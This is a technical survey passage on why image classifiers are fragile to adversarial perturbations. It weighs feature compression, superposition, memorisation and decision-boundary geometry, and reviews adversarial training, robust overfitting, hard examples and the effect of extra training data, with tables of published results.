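Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, compare a network with the nearest-example rule, which they call the optimal classifier. Their simplest theorem assumes d classes with one training example each. Each example is a list of d random numbers from a standard bell curve, so its length is about √d, and any two examples are about √(2d) apart. To change the nearest-example rule's answer, an attacker must move an example at least half that distance, or about 39 for d = 3,072.

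The theorem assumes a linear network that fits the examples exactly. On each example, the correct class has a score of 1 and every other class has a score of 0. The proof then goes like this:

1. A class's score is w · x for some weight vector w. For the score to be 0 on the other d − 1 examples, w must be perpendicular to all of them.
2. In d dimensions, only one line is perpendicular to d − 1 random examples, so w must lie along it.
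3. The class's own example is spread over all d directions. Its component along w is a single bell-curve number, typically around 1 in size.
4. The attacker cancels this component, which lowers the correct score to 0, and makes another small change that raises a different class's score to 1.

The whole perturbation typically has length about 2, regardless of d. The network therefore withstands perturbations only about 1/√d as large as the nearest-example rule does, up to a constant factor. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression because all d components of an example help identify it, but the network uses only one.

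This proof relies mainly on the requirement that scores be exactly 0. A linear network could instead use each example, divided by d, as the weights for its class. The other classes' scores would then be close to 0 but not exactly 0, and the network would be almost as robust as the nearest-example rule. Its weights would also be much smaller, and gradient descent on a linear classifier tends towards small weights.

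Another of their theorems avoids this objection. Its dataset has 2ᵈ examples, each a sum of d random vectors with plus or minus signs, and the label is the sign on the last vector. A linear network that outputs exactly this label has to ignore the other d − 1 vectors. It can use only the part of the last vector that is perpendicular to all of them, which again has a length of around 1 rather than √d. But the theorem compares a straight boundary with a rule that stores every example, so the comparison partly measures the limits of linear networks.

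For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues imagine walking in a straight line from an image to the nearest image of another class. Let g be the difference between the two classes' scores, and θ the angle between the walk and the direction in which g changes fastest. The walk changes g at a rate of ‖∇g‖ cos θ per unit of distance, whereas an attacker who follows the gradient changes it at the full rate ‖∇g‖. If the gradient's size stays about the same, then

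length of attack ≈ (average size of cos θ) × distance between the images

In d dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 1/√d, which gives the same factor as the theorems.

This formula describes a tilted boundary like the one in the earlier example of data on a line, where a tilt of k = 10 gives a cosine of 0.1. It doesn't explain why training would produce the tilt.

### Checking the compression formula

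Gao and colleagues compared the theory with trained networks. The table gives the size of each attack as a share of the largest attack they believe the optimal classifier can withstand.

| Network and data | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 12 dimensions, average of 18 networks | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| ReLU, 17 dimensions | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Convolutional, five MNIST images | 0.28 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.82 |
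| Inception-ResNet-v2, four ImageNet photographs | 0.035 to 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

The linear average leaves out two networks that fitted all their training examples but didn't learn the weights the theory assumes. In a separate set of ten runs, one such network was about ten times as robust as predicted, by the same measure. So a network can fit its training examples without compressing them this much.

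For MNIST, the researchers erased part of the upper stroke of a handwritten 7 until the network classified it as a 1, then compared the two versions. The prediction was close for four of the five images. But for four of the five, the attack had to be more than half the size of the largest attack the optimal classifier would withstand, so there was little fragility to explain.

The ImageNet test paired each of four photographs of English springer spaniels with the most similar photograph of an Afghan hound. The cosines averaged only about 0.002 to 0.003 in most pairs, roughly what a random direction would give at the network's usual input size of 299 × 299 pixels. On their own, such cosines predict attacks less than a tenth as large as the ones the researchers found. The better predictions in the table also use the gradient's measured size, which was much larger along parts of the path than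 at the original photograph. The match therefore depends on large changes in gradient size, which the simple argument assumes do not occur.

The nearest-example rule is also a doubtful standard for photographs. A good classifier should ignore most of the difference between two pictures of dogs, so its gradient would also point well away from the line between them. Gao and colleagues gave a 2026 abstract of the same work a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

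### Three features in a plane

The superposition account describes almost the opposite problem, a network that keeps too many features for the space it has. Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three features as unit vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃, 120° apart. The inner product of any two is −½. If the features have strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer holds

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃

and the network reads feature 1 as

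v₁ · h = a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃

Raising one feature by 1 therefore lowers the readings of the other two by ½ each. This is called interference, and it does no harm while only one feature is active. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros. The network can store three features in two numbers as long as the features are sparse, meaning rarely active together.

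An attacker can activate them together. Suppose the network reports a cat when the reading of feature 1 is above 0.5. With a separate dimension for each feature, the attacker would have to lower feature 1 from 1 to 0.5. In superposition, the attacker only has to lower feature 1 by 0.25 and raise the other two by 0.25 each. The cat feature is then still three times as strong as either of the others, but its reading falls to 0.75 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.5.

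The effect grows with the number of features. If a layer stores 1,000 features in random directions in 100 dimensions, two features overlap by about 0.08 on average. Changing every feature by 0.01, each with the most harmful sign, shifts the value read for a single feature by about 0.8. With random signs, the typical shift is 0.03. An attacker controls pixels rather than features, so this matters only if a small change to the pixels can change many features at once.

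Whether overlap does harm depends on how the features are arranged. The 120° arrangement is safe if the network picks the feature with the highest reading, because the readings of features 1 and 2 differ by 1.5(a₁ − a₂) and feature 3 cancels out. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives an arrangement where feature 3 doesn't cancel out, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. The difference is then a₁ − a₂ + √2·a₃. If only feature 2 is active at first, with strength 1, an attacker can lower it to 0.75, raise feature 1 to 0.25 and raise feature 3 to about 0.35. Features 1 and 2 then have equal readings, although feature 2 is still more than twice as strong as any other.

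### Toy networks

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any perturbation. Each class has some numbers that count as evidence for it, and the class with the largest total is correct. A linear network squeezes all the evidence into a few dimensions before choosing a class. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts to create adversarial examples produced none, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

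With more classes than dimensions, robust accuracy fell. The table gives it for a budget of 0.2.

| Size of network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes could make the task more fragile even without superposition, because the leading totals would be closer together. But that can't be the whole explanation, because robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions.

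The researchers also found that the attack directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the predicted direction is the gradient of a linear network, which an attack would follow with or without superposition.

Their result on transfer is more informative. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the data had a strong pattern of correlations, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. Superposition can therefore explain transfer if the data determine which features overlap.

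Gorton and Lewis tested cause and effect in both directions. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and try to reconstruct all 100, so an attack succeeds by increasing the reconstruction error. These networks store more features when the features are sparser, so the researchers controlled superposition by varying sparsity. Across 30 networks, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension. It dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which also suggests that the arrangement of features matters.

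They then trained the same kind of network on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. So superposition affected robustness and was itself affected by training for robustness. But the robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so something else must also have contributed to their robustness.

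### Image networks

Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real image network, so they could test only whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. They took 18-layer ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained adversarially with several perturbation budgets. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each image network's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. At any given number of features, the autoencoder made smaller errors on the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation.

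Adversarial training may instead make a network ignore fine detail. Its activity would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct, even if its features overlapped as much as before.

They also counted active features. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average number from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many features at once. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. An autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also use more features simply because it describes unusual activity poorly.

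Stevinson and colleagues did control superposition in an image network, though only in its last layers. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the ten class scores, and varied that layer's width. The overlap in the table is the average absolute cosine between two classes' weight vectors. The last column, calculated from their results, is the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack.

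| Width | Overlap | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Share that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

Overlap shaped the attacks at width 2, where the overlaps between classes closely predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. At width 10 the correlation was only 0.16, but the attacks succeeded about as often. The wider network was therefore about as fragile, despite having almost no harmful overlap in its last layer. Its overlap of 0.12 is close to the 0.11 of ten vectors spaced as evenly as the three at 120°, an arrangement in which the effects of other classes cancel out.

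Stevinson and colleagues argue from these results that fragility isn't simply a loss of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with width while robust accuracy stayed low. They claim that superposition is sufficient for fragility, but not that it is necessary. Their experiment didn't change the overlap in earlier layers, which could still be responsible.

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey et al., 2026) finds that networks with a more compressible structure are more vulnerable, even after adversarial training. Compressibility can affect a network in ways other than making features overlap, for instance by concentrating its sensitivity in a few directions.

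### Why adversarially trained models store fewer features

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, investigated the cause of Gorton and Lewis's result using the same kind of toy network. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The weak features stood in for non-robust ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

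Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. Storing a feature that an attacker can easily change increases the error on attacked inputs, so the network reduces that error by not storing it.

The design makes this outcome very likely. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average length of an input, and the strong features account for nearly all of that length. The budget was roughly five to seven times the largest value a weak feature could have, so the attacker could overwrite any one of them. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarially trained networks were already known to drop more features. The toy network has no classes, so its weak features are non-robust only in the sense that they are faint.

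If Elimadi is right, the case for superposition as a cause of fragility is weaker. Adversarial training would remove fragile features, which would reduce superposition as a side effect. Robust image networks would then show less superposition even if interference between features had never helped an attacker.

### Comparison with the other explanations

Neither account needs memorisation. Stevinson and colleagues' task has no wrong labels, and its networks are fragile because general rules overlap. Gao and colleagues' first theorem involves fitting individual examples, but in their theorem with 2ᵈ examples, a simple rule applies to every example.

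The features can also be real. In the plane example, feature 1 may be an excellent sign of a cat, and it might be hard for an attacker to reverse if it had its own dimension. Stevinson and colleagues therefore argue that a feature's robustness depends on how a network stores it as well as on the data. Gao and colleagues also attribute the fragility to the network. In a news item from the University of Iowa (2026), co-author Ziqing Lu describes a trained network as "effectively only looking at a small subset of meaningful features". The researchers think a non-robust feature may be a fragment of a robust one, so removing it from the data would be a mistake.

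If compression causes the fragility, a network should use more of the information that separates the classes, but if superposition causes it, the network should store fewer features or have more dimensions to store them in.

Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiments are harder to explain by superposition. Suppose an attack makes a truck look like a car to one network by slightly strengthening ship features and weakening horse features. A new network trained on such images, labelled as cars, would learn to associate those changes with cars, which wouldn't obviously help it to recognise real cars. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. This could explain the result if the new network developed the same overlaps between features, and Stevinson and colleagues did find similar overlaps across training runs. But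 it is simpler to suppose that the perturbations contain faint car features.

Superposition fits more easily with the geometric account. Natural images rarely activate many unrelated features slightly at once, so a perturbation that does this will usually move the image off the data manifold.

### Cause or companion?

To show that superposition causes fragility in image networks, researchers would have to change the overlap between features while keeping the features, training data and clean accuracy the same. One way would be to penalise overlap in every layer during training, without using adversarial examples. If superposition is a major cause, robust accuracy under a strong attack such as AutoAttack should rise as overlap falls. If overlap falls and robust accuracy doesn't rise, superposition probably accompanies fragility without being a major cause.

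The reverse experiment would start with a robust network and force the same features into fewer dimensions. Robust accuracy should then fall by more than any loss of clean accuracy can explain. In both experiments, researchers would have to check that the network hadn't gained or lost non-robust features, since Elimadi's result suggests these can change together with superposition.

A more precise test would target single features. In their toy task, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. Researchers could do the same for a feature inside an image network. If attacks work through interference between overlapping features, removing one feature's overlap should protect it, while equally faint features that still overlap should remain as easy to attack as before.

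## What does adversarial training reveal about the cause?

Adversarial training uses the same images and labels as ordinary training but a different loss. Comparing the two therefore helps to distinguish fragility caused by the loss from fragility caused by fitting every label.

Adversarially trained networks appear to memorise more of their training labels than ordinary networks do, yet they are far more robust, which counts against memorisation as the main cause. Memorisation still seems to lower their robust accuracy by several percentage points. They also improve a lot with extra data, which the memorisation and geometry accounts can each partly explain.

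### What the new loss penalises

On a finite training set of n images, the min-max objective given earlier becomes

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

Adversarial training is empirical risk minimisation with each image replaced by the permitted altered copy that has the highest loss. In the example of data on a line in a plane, the classifier sign(x₁ + k · x₂) has the same ordinary loss for every tilt k. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can lower the score for the correct class from 1 to 1 − ε(1 + |k|). For ε = 0.1, the score falls to 0.9 with no tilt and to −0.1 with k = 10. The adversarial loss is therefore lowest when there is no tilt.

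The same penalty discourages a network from using non-robust features, and adversarially trained networks also show less superposition. The success of adversarial training therefore doesn't favour any one of these accounts. Adversarial training is a better test of memorisation, because the network still has to fit the same labels.

A variant called TRADES splits the loss for each image into two parts:

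L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(xᵢ) ‖ f(xᵢ + δ) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's class probabilities change under attack, and β sets the weight given to that change. The first part fits the network's predictions to the label, and the second penalises sensitivity to the attack without using the label.

### How robust are the best networks?

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. Bunzel lists a version of the same network with an extra operation as the most robust, at 75.28%. Another attack lowers this version's robust accuracy to 73.10%, so the extra operation seems to have hindered AutoAttack without making the network more robust. Mądry and colleagues' original method scores 44.04%.

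On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the highest leaderboard figure in Bunzel's comparison is 62.12%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report 71.0% for a billion-parameter model trained on more than a billion captioned web images. Although they trained it only against L∞ attacks, it also beat earlier networks trained that way by about 14 points under L2 attacks. In mid-2026, the newest models on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

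### Can adversarial training fit random labels?

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a 28-layer network with adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255. Standard adversarial training failed to fit the labels, but TRADES, another adversarial training method, fitted nearly all of them, both on clean images and under a ten-step attack.

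The failure came from the search for parameters, not a lack of capacity. In standard adversarial training, slightly changing the parameters can make a different perturbation the worst one, so the direction of the next step can change abruptly. TRADES avoids this by fitting the clean images first. Over roughly the first 25 epochs, its accuracy on clean training images rose while its accuracy under attack did not. Standard adversarial training also succeeded when Dong and colleagues started with the clean loss and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss.

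So a network can memorise a meaningless label and keep giving it when an attacker changes the image. Bubeck and Sellke had pointed out that a large enough model could fit noise smoothly, and here adversarial training found a solution that was stable around each training image. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary gradient descent also memorised random labels, but the resulting networks were vulnerable to small changes. The random-label experiment doesn't show what happens on new images, which have no correct random label.

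### Why robust accuracy falls late in training

With the true labels, adversarial training can reach almost 100% accuracy on the training images even under attack. Robust accuracy on test images peaks much earlier and then declines, a pattern called robust overfitting. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with an 18-layer network, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% at its best point to 41.84% at the end of training. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 83.75% to 84.82%.

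Dong and colleagues blame the labels. Adversarial training normally pushes the network to give the correct class a probability of 100%, even for the worst perturbed copy of an image. That may be unreasonable for a cat that already looks somewhat like a dog. The original label is correct, but complete confidence is not justified for every perturbation allowed in training, so the network can reach it only by memorising the image.

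Two observations support this explanation. Robust overfitting did not occur at small budgets, where perturbed copies stay closer to the original. Much the same training images were also difficult for two networks with different random seeds (the rank correlation between their losses was 0.85), so the difficulty seems to come largely from the images.

The remedy was to penalise the network when its predictions moved away from a running average of its earlier ones, which discourages it from becoming fully confident about difficult images. The best robust accuracy rose to 50.59%, and robust accuracy was still 49.62% at the end of training.

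Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, identified the difficult images by comparing 60 robust networks of each design, each taken at its highest robust accuracy. The table shows, for each design, how many of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images all 60 networks got wrong.

| Network design | Images that all 60 networks got wrong |
|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2, a small network | 8,979 |
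| 18-layer network | 5,217 |
| Wide 28-layer network | 1,697 |
| Wide 34-layer network | 1,559 |

The number of difficult images falls so sharply in larger networks that wrong labels can't account for most of them. Many of these images apparently contain robust patterns that a larger network can learn but a small one can't represent.

Lee and Chung also trained networks to copy the probabilities given by another robust network, the teacher. Robust overfitting was milder when the teacher was the same kind of network saved at its best epoch, and worse when the teacher was saved at its last epoch, after it had overfitted.

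They prove that something similar happens in a two-layer model. If the teacher is confident about images whose robust pattern the student can't represent, the student memorises random noise in those images, and this noise eventually outweighs the robust pattern the student has learned from other images. If the teacher is uncertain about them, training does little to make the student memorise the noise. The proof assumes that the student can't detect the pattern, so it shows how robust overfitting could arise, but not that real networks have this limitation.

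### Hard examples

Removing the difficult images is a more direct test. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. An adversarially trained network reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in its training set, but 0% when they were left out. On the 5,000 easiest images, robust accuracy stayed well above zero even when they were left out.

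By Feldman's test, applied to answers under attack, the network had memorised the hard images. The way the images were selected makes the contrast larger, since images that networks often get wrong during training are likely to be wrong when left out too. But the selection method doesn't explain why training on the hard images helps so little on other images. Leaving out the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy on the test set from 51.80% to 53.36%, even though it removed a fifth of the data. Leaving out the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

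The hard images do contain useful information, as the results of training on only 10,000 images show:

| Training images | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

With ordinary training, a network learned almost as much from the hard images as from the easy ones, but adversarial training on the hard images failed. The hard images therefore seem to contain patterns that predict labels but can be reversed by an attacker, which is consistent with the non-robust-features account. When adversarial training rules out those patterns, the network has little left to use except details of individual images.

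Lee and colleagues also prove that adding hard examples lowers robust accuracy, but their model assumes that hard examples contain only non-robust features and a feature to memorise. In the experiments, which are better evidence, removing hard images improved robustness only up to about the hardest 20% of the training set, and the benefit shrank at smaller budgets. So the network learns something robust even from some fairly hard images.

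### More memorisation and more robustness

Feldman's memorisation score, averaged over the training set, is roughly training accuracy minus test accuracy, so this gap gives a rough estimate of how much each method memorises. The standard CIFAR-10 network has a test accuracy of 94.78%, so its average score is about 5% if it fits all its training labels. The same calculation gives about 15% for Dong and colleagues' adversarially trained network at the end of training.

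The two networks have different designs, and the calculation assumes that both fit nearly every training label. Still, the network with roughly three times as much memorisation has a robust accuracy of 41.84%, and the ordinary one has 0%. If the amount of memorisation determined how fragile a network is, the ordinary network should be the more robust one.

Memorisation could still be the cause if the harm depends on how a network memorises. Ordinary training requires the right label only at the memorised image itself, so the network might fit it with a boundary that passes close to many other images. Adversarial training requires the same label throughout a region around the image, which rules out some of the harmful boundaries. This is plausible, and Paleka and Sanyal suggested something similar. But it would mean that memorisation does serious harm only because the ordinary loss doesn't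 rule out such boundaries. It also doesn't explain why Becker and colleagues' penalty on memorisation barely improved an ordinary network's robustness.

The evidence for memorisation is stronger in comparisons between networks trained with the same loss. Robust accuracy fell by about six percentage points as the adversarially trained network fitted the difficult images, and in a separate experiment, removing the hardest images raised it by 1.6 points. Both effects are much smaller than the increase from 0% to 47.74% that came with the new loss.

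Lee and colleagues also found that giving random labels to the 5,000 hardest images barely changed robust accuracy after adversarial training, while random labels on the 5,000 easiest images lowered it steadily during training. The result for hard images resembles Paleka and Sanyal's CIFAR-10 result for human labelling errors, which also tend to involve unusual images.

### How the boundary changes

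If the geometry account is right, adversarial training should move the class boundary away from natural images. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary in random directions between these.

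The boundary was close to the images in many directions at once. The perturbations became noticeable only after about the 50th direction in the ordinary network, compared with about the 20th in the adversarially trained one. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as directions were added. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny isolated pockets, and it makes it less likely that an ordinary network is fragile merely because a few memorised mistakes lie near each image.

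Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the images, as any successful defence must, and made it flatter. Some flattening is expected, because enlarging a curved shape reduces its curvature. But the boundary was also flatter between pairs of natural test images, where the researchers located it without using an attack. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design or test accuracy did.

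The flatter boundary is awkward for Shamir and colleagues' dimpled-manifold model, which predicts sharper bends after adversarial training. However, Paiton and colleagues measured only test images, so sharp bends around hard training images could have escaped them. (Rajput's worse layout score after adversarial training doesn't conflict with these results, because it describes the network's internal representation and not the boundary.)

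The mix of classes near each image also changed. The researchers recorded which wrong class each perturbation led to and calculated the entropy, which is higher when the classes are more evenly mixed. It rose for every class except birds and ships, for example from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats and from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer. They interpret this as a weaker link between closeness and meaning, since an image's neighbours are less concentrated in a few classes. The entropy might also have risen because perturbations of the robust network are longer and can therefore reach more classes. Either way, moving the boundary outwards did not leave each class surrounded just by the classes it most resembles.

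### How far should a robust boundary move?

These measurements describe the boundaries that training finds. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, asked where the best possible robust boundary would be. They compared it with the boundary of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate on natural data. For two classes and a classifier that can take any shape, they prove that the largest distance between the two boundaries within a bounded region is at most

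- C√ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners
- Cε if the Bayes boundary is smooth

where C depends on the data but not on ε. An earlier bound was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), which is almost 1 for any realistic budget when d = 3,072.

As a one-dimensional example of the linear case, suppose two classes follow bell curves with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the class with mean −1 is three times as common. The Bayes boundary is at ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. If an attacker can move an input by up to ε, the best boundary is at (½ ln 3)/(1 − ε). This is 0.61 for ε = 0.1 and 0.69 for ε = 0.2, so the boundary moves by a little more than half of ε.

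The theorem suggests that robustness need not require a very different boundary, but it is of little use for images. Even in the smooth case, C typically grows in proportion to the dimension d. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, ε × d is about 96. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so the bound restricts the boundary only if the remaining factor in C is smaller than about 0.01.

The theorem also assumes that every possible input has some chance of occurring, and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other as an input moves away from the boundary. Data that lie on a line in a plane break the first assumption. When that assumption holds, the ordinary population risk determines the boundary everywhere, so there are no empty regions off the data manifold where the boundary could tilt freely. The theorem therefore can't settle whether such regions make real networks fragile.

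### Why robustness needs more data

Morris and colleagues extend their result to finite training sets, but the extension requires a number of examples that grows at least roughly as fast as ε^(−1.5d) as ε shrinks. For ε = 8/255, this is more than 10²² examples even when d = 10, ignoring constants. Real networks become fairly robust with far fewer examples, though training them to be robust still takes more data than ordinary training.

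Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues drew attention to this need in 2018. According to Dong and colleagues, Schmidt's team found that a network could reach almost 100% robust accuracy on its training set but do much worse on test images.

A simple model shows why robustness can take more data. Suppose each input has 3,072 numbers. One class has a mean of 1 or −1 in each position, in a pattern the learner doesn't know, and the other class has the opposite means. Each number also has random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner flips the signs of the inputs from one class, averages all the training inputs, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The attacker can change each number by 0.5.

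| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 54% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 93% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

When a model is trained on few examples, its weights contain a lot of noise. On a new natural input, the effects of this noise mostly cancel out, but an attacker can change the input so that they all push the score the same way. Training on more examples reduces the noise by averaging it out.

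In this model, too little data makes the classifier fragile even though it memorises practically nothing in Feldman's sense. With five training examples, leaving one out would hardly ever change the classifier's answer on that example, yet robust accuracy is only 54%. So if more data helps, that does not prove that memorised labels were the problem.

Large gains from data also appear in real networks. The table gives RobustBench results for one design, a wide 70-layer network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Image generators produced the synthetic images.

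| Additional training images | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Images from outside CIFAR-10 | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The training methods also changed over these years, so data doesn't explain all of the gains. But the first two rows come from the same paper and differ by almost nine points. The 2023 network used half as many synthetic images as the second 2021 network but was 4.6 points more robust, probably in part because its images came from a better generator.

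### Does the benefit of data favour memorisation or geometry?

The memorisation account can explain part of the gain. A network trained on millions of different images has less opportunity to memorise each one, and hard images make up a smaller share of the total if most of the new ones are easier. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this should help, but removing hard images gained only 1.6 points, far less than the gains in the table.

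The geometry account explains why the benefit of more data depends on the training loss. Stutz and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, more natural images barely help against ordinary attacks, which mostly move images off the manifold. Adversarial training adds perturbed copies around every image, so each new image also constrains the network in off-manifold directions. Synthetic images can help in the same way because they fill gaps along the manifold.

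Robustness therefore seems to depend on both the data and the loss. Extra data does little for robustness unless the loss penalises sensitivity. Even with that penalty, a network trained on a small dataset will memorise hard images or rely on noisy estimates. The non-robust features explanation is consistent with this, since more natural data would only teach an ordinary network to use those features more accurately.

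Researchers could separate the causes by enlarging the dataset step by step, keeping the network and the adversarial loss fixed, and comparing robust accuracy on training and test images. If memorisation is what limits adversarial training, robust test accuracy should stop rising once it matches robust training accuracy. If it keeps rising, the new images must be helping in some other way. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's training set, and its robust accuracy was still about 16 points below their estimate for people. Measuring how much of that shortfall also appears on the training images would show how much of it memorisation can't explain.
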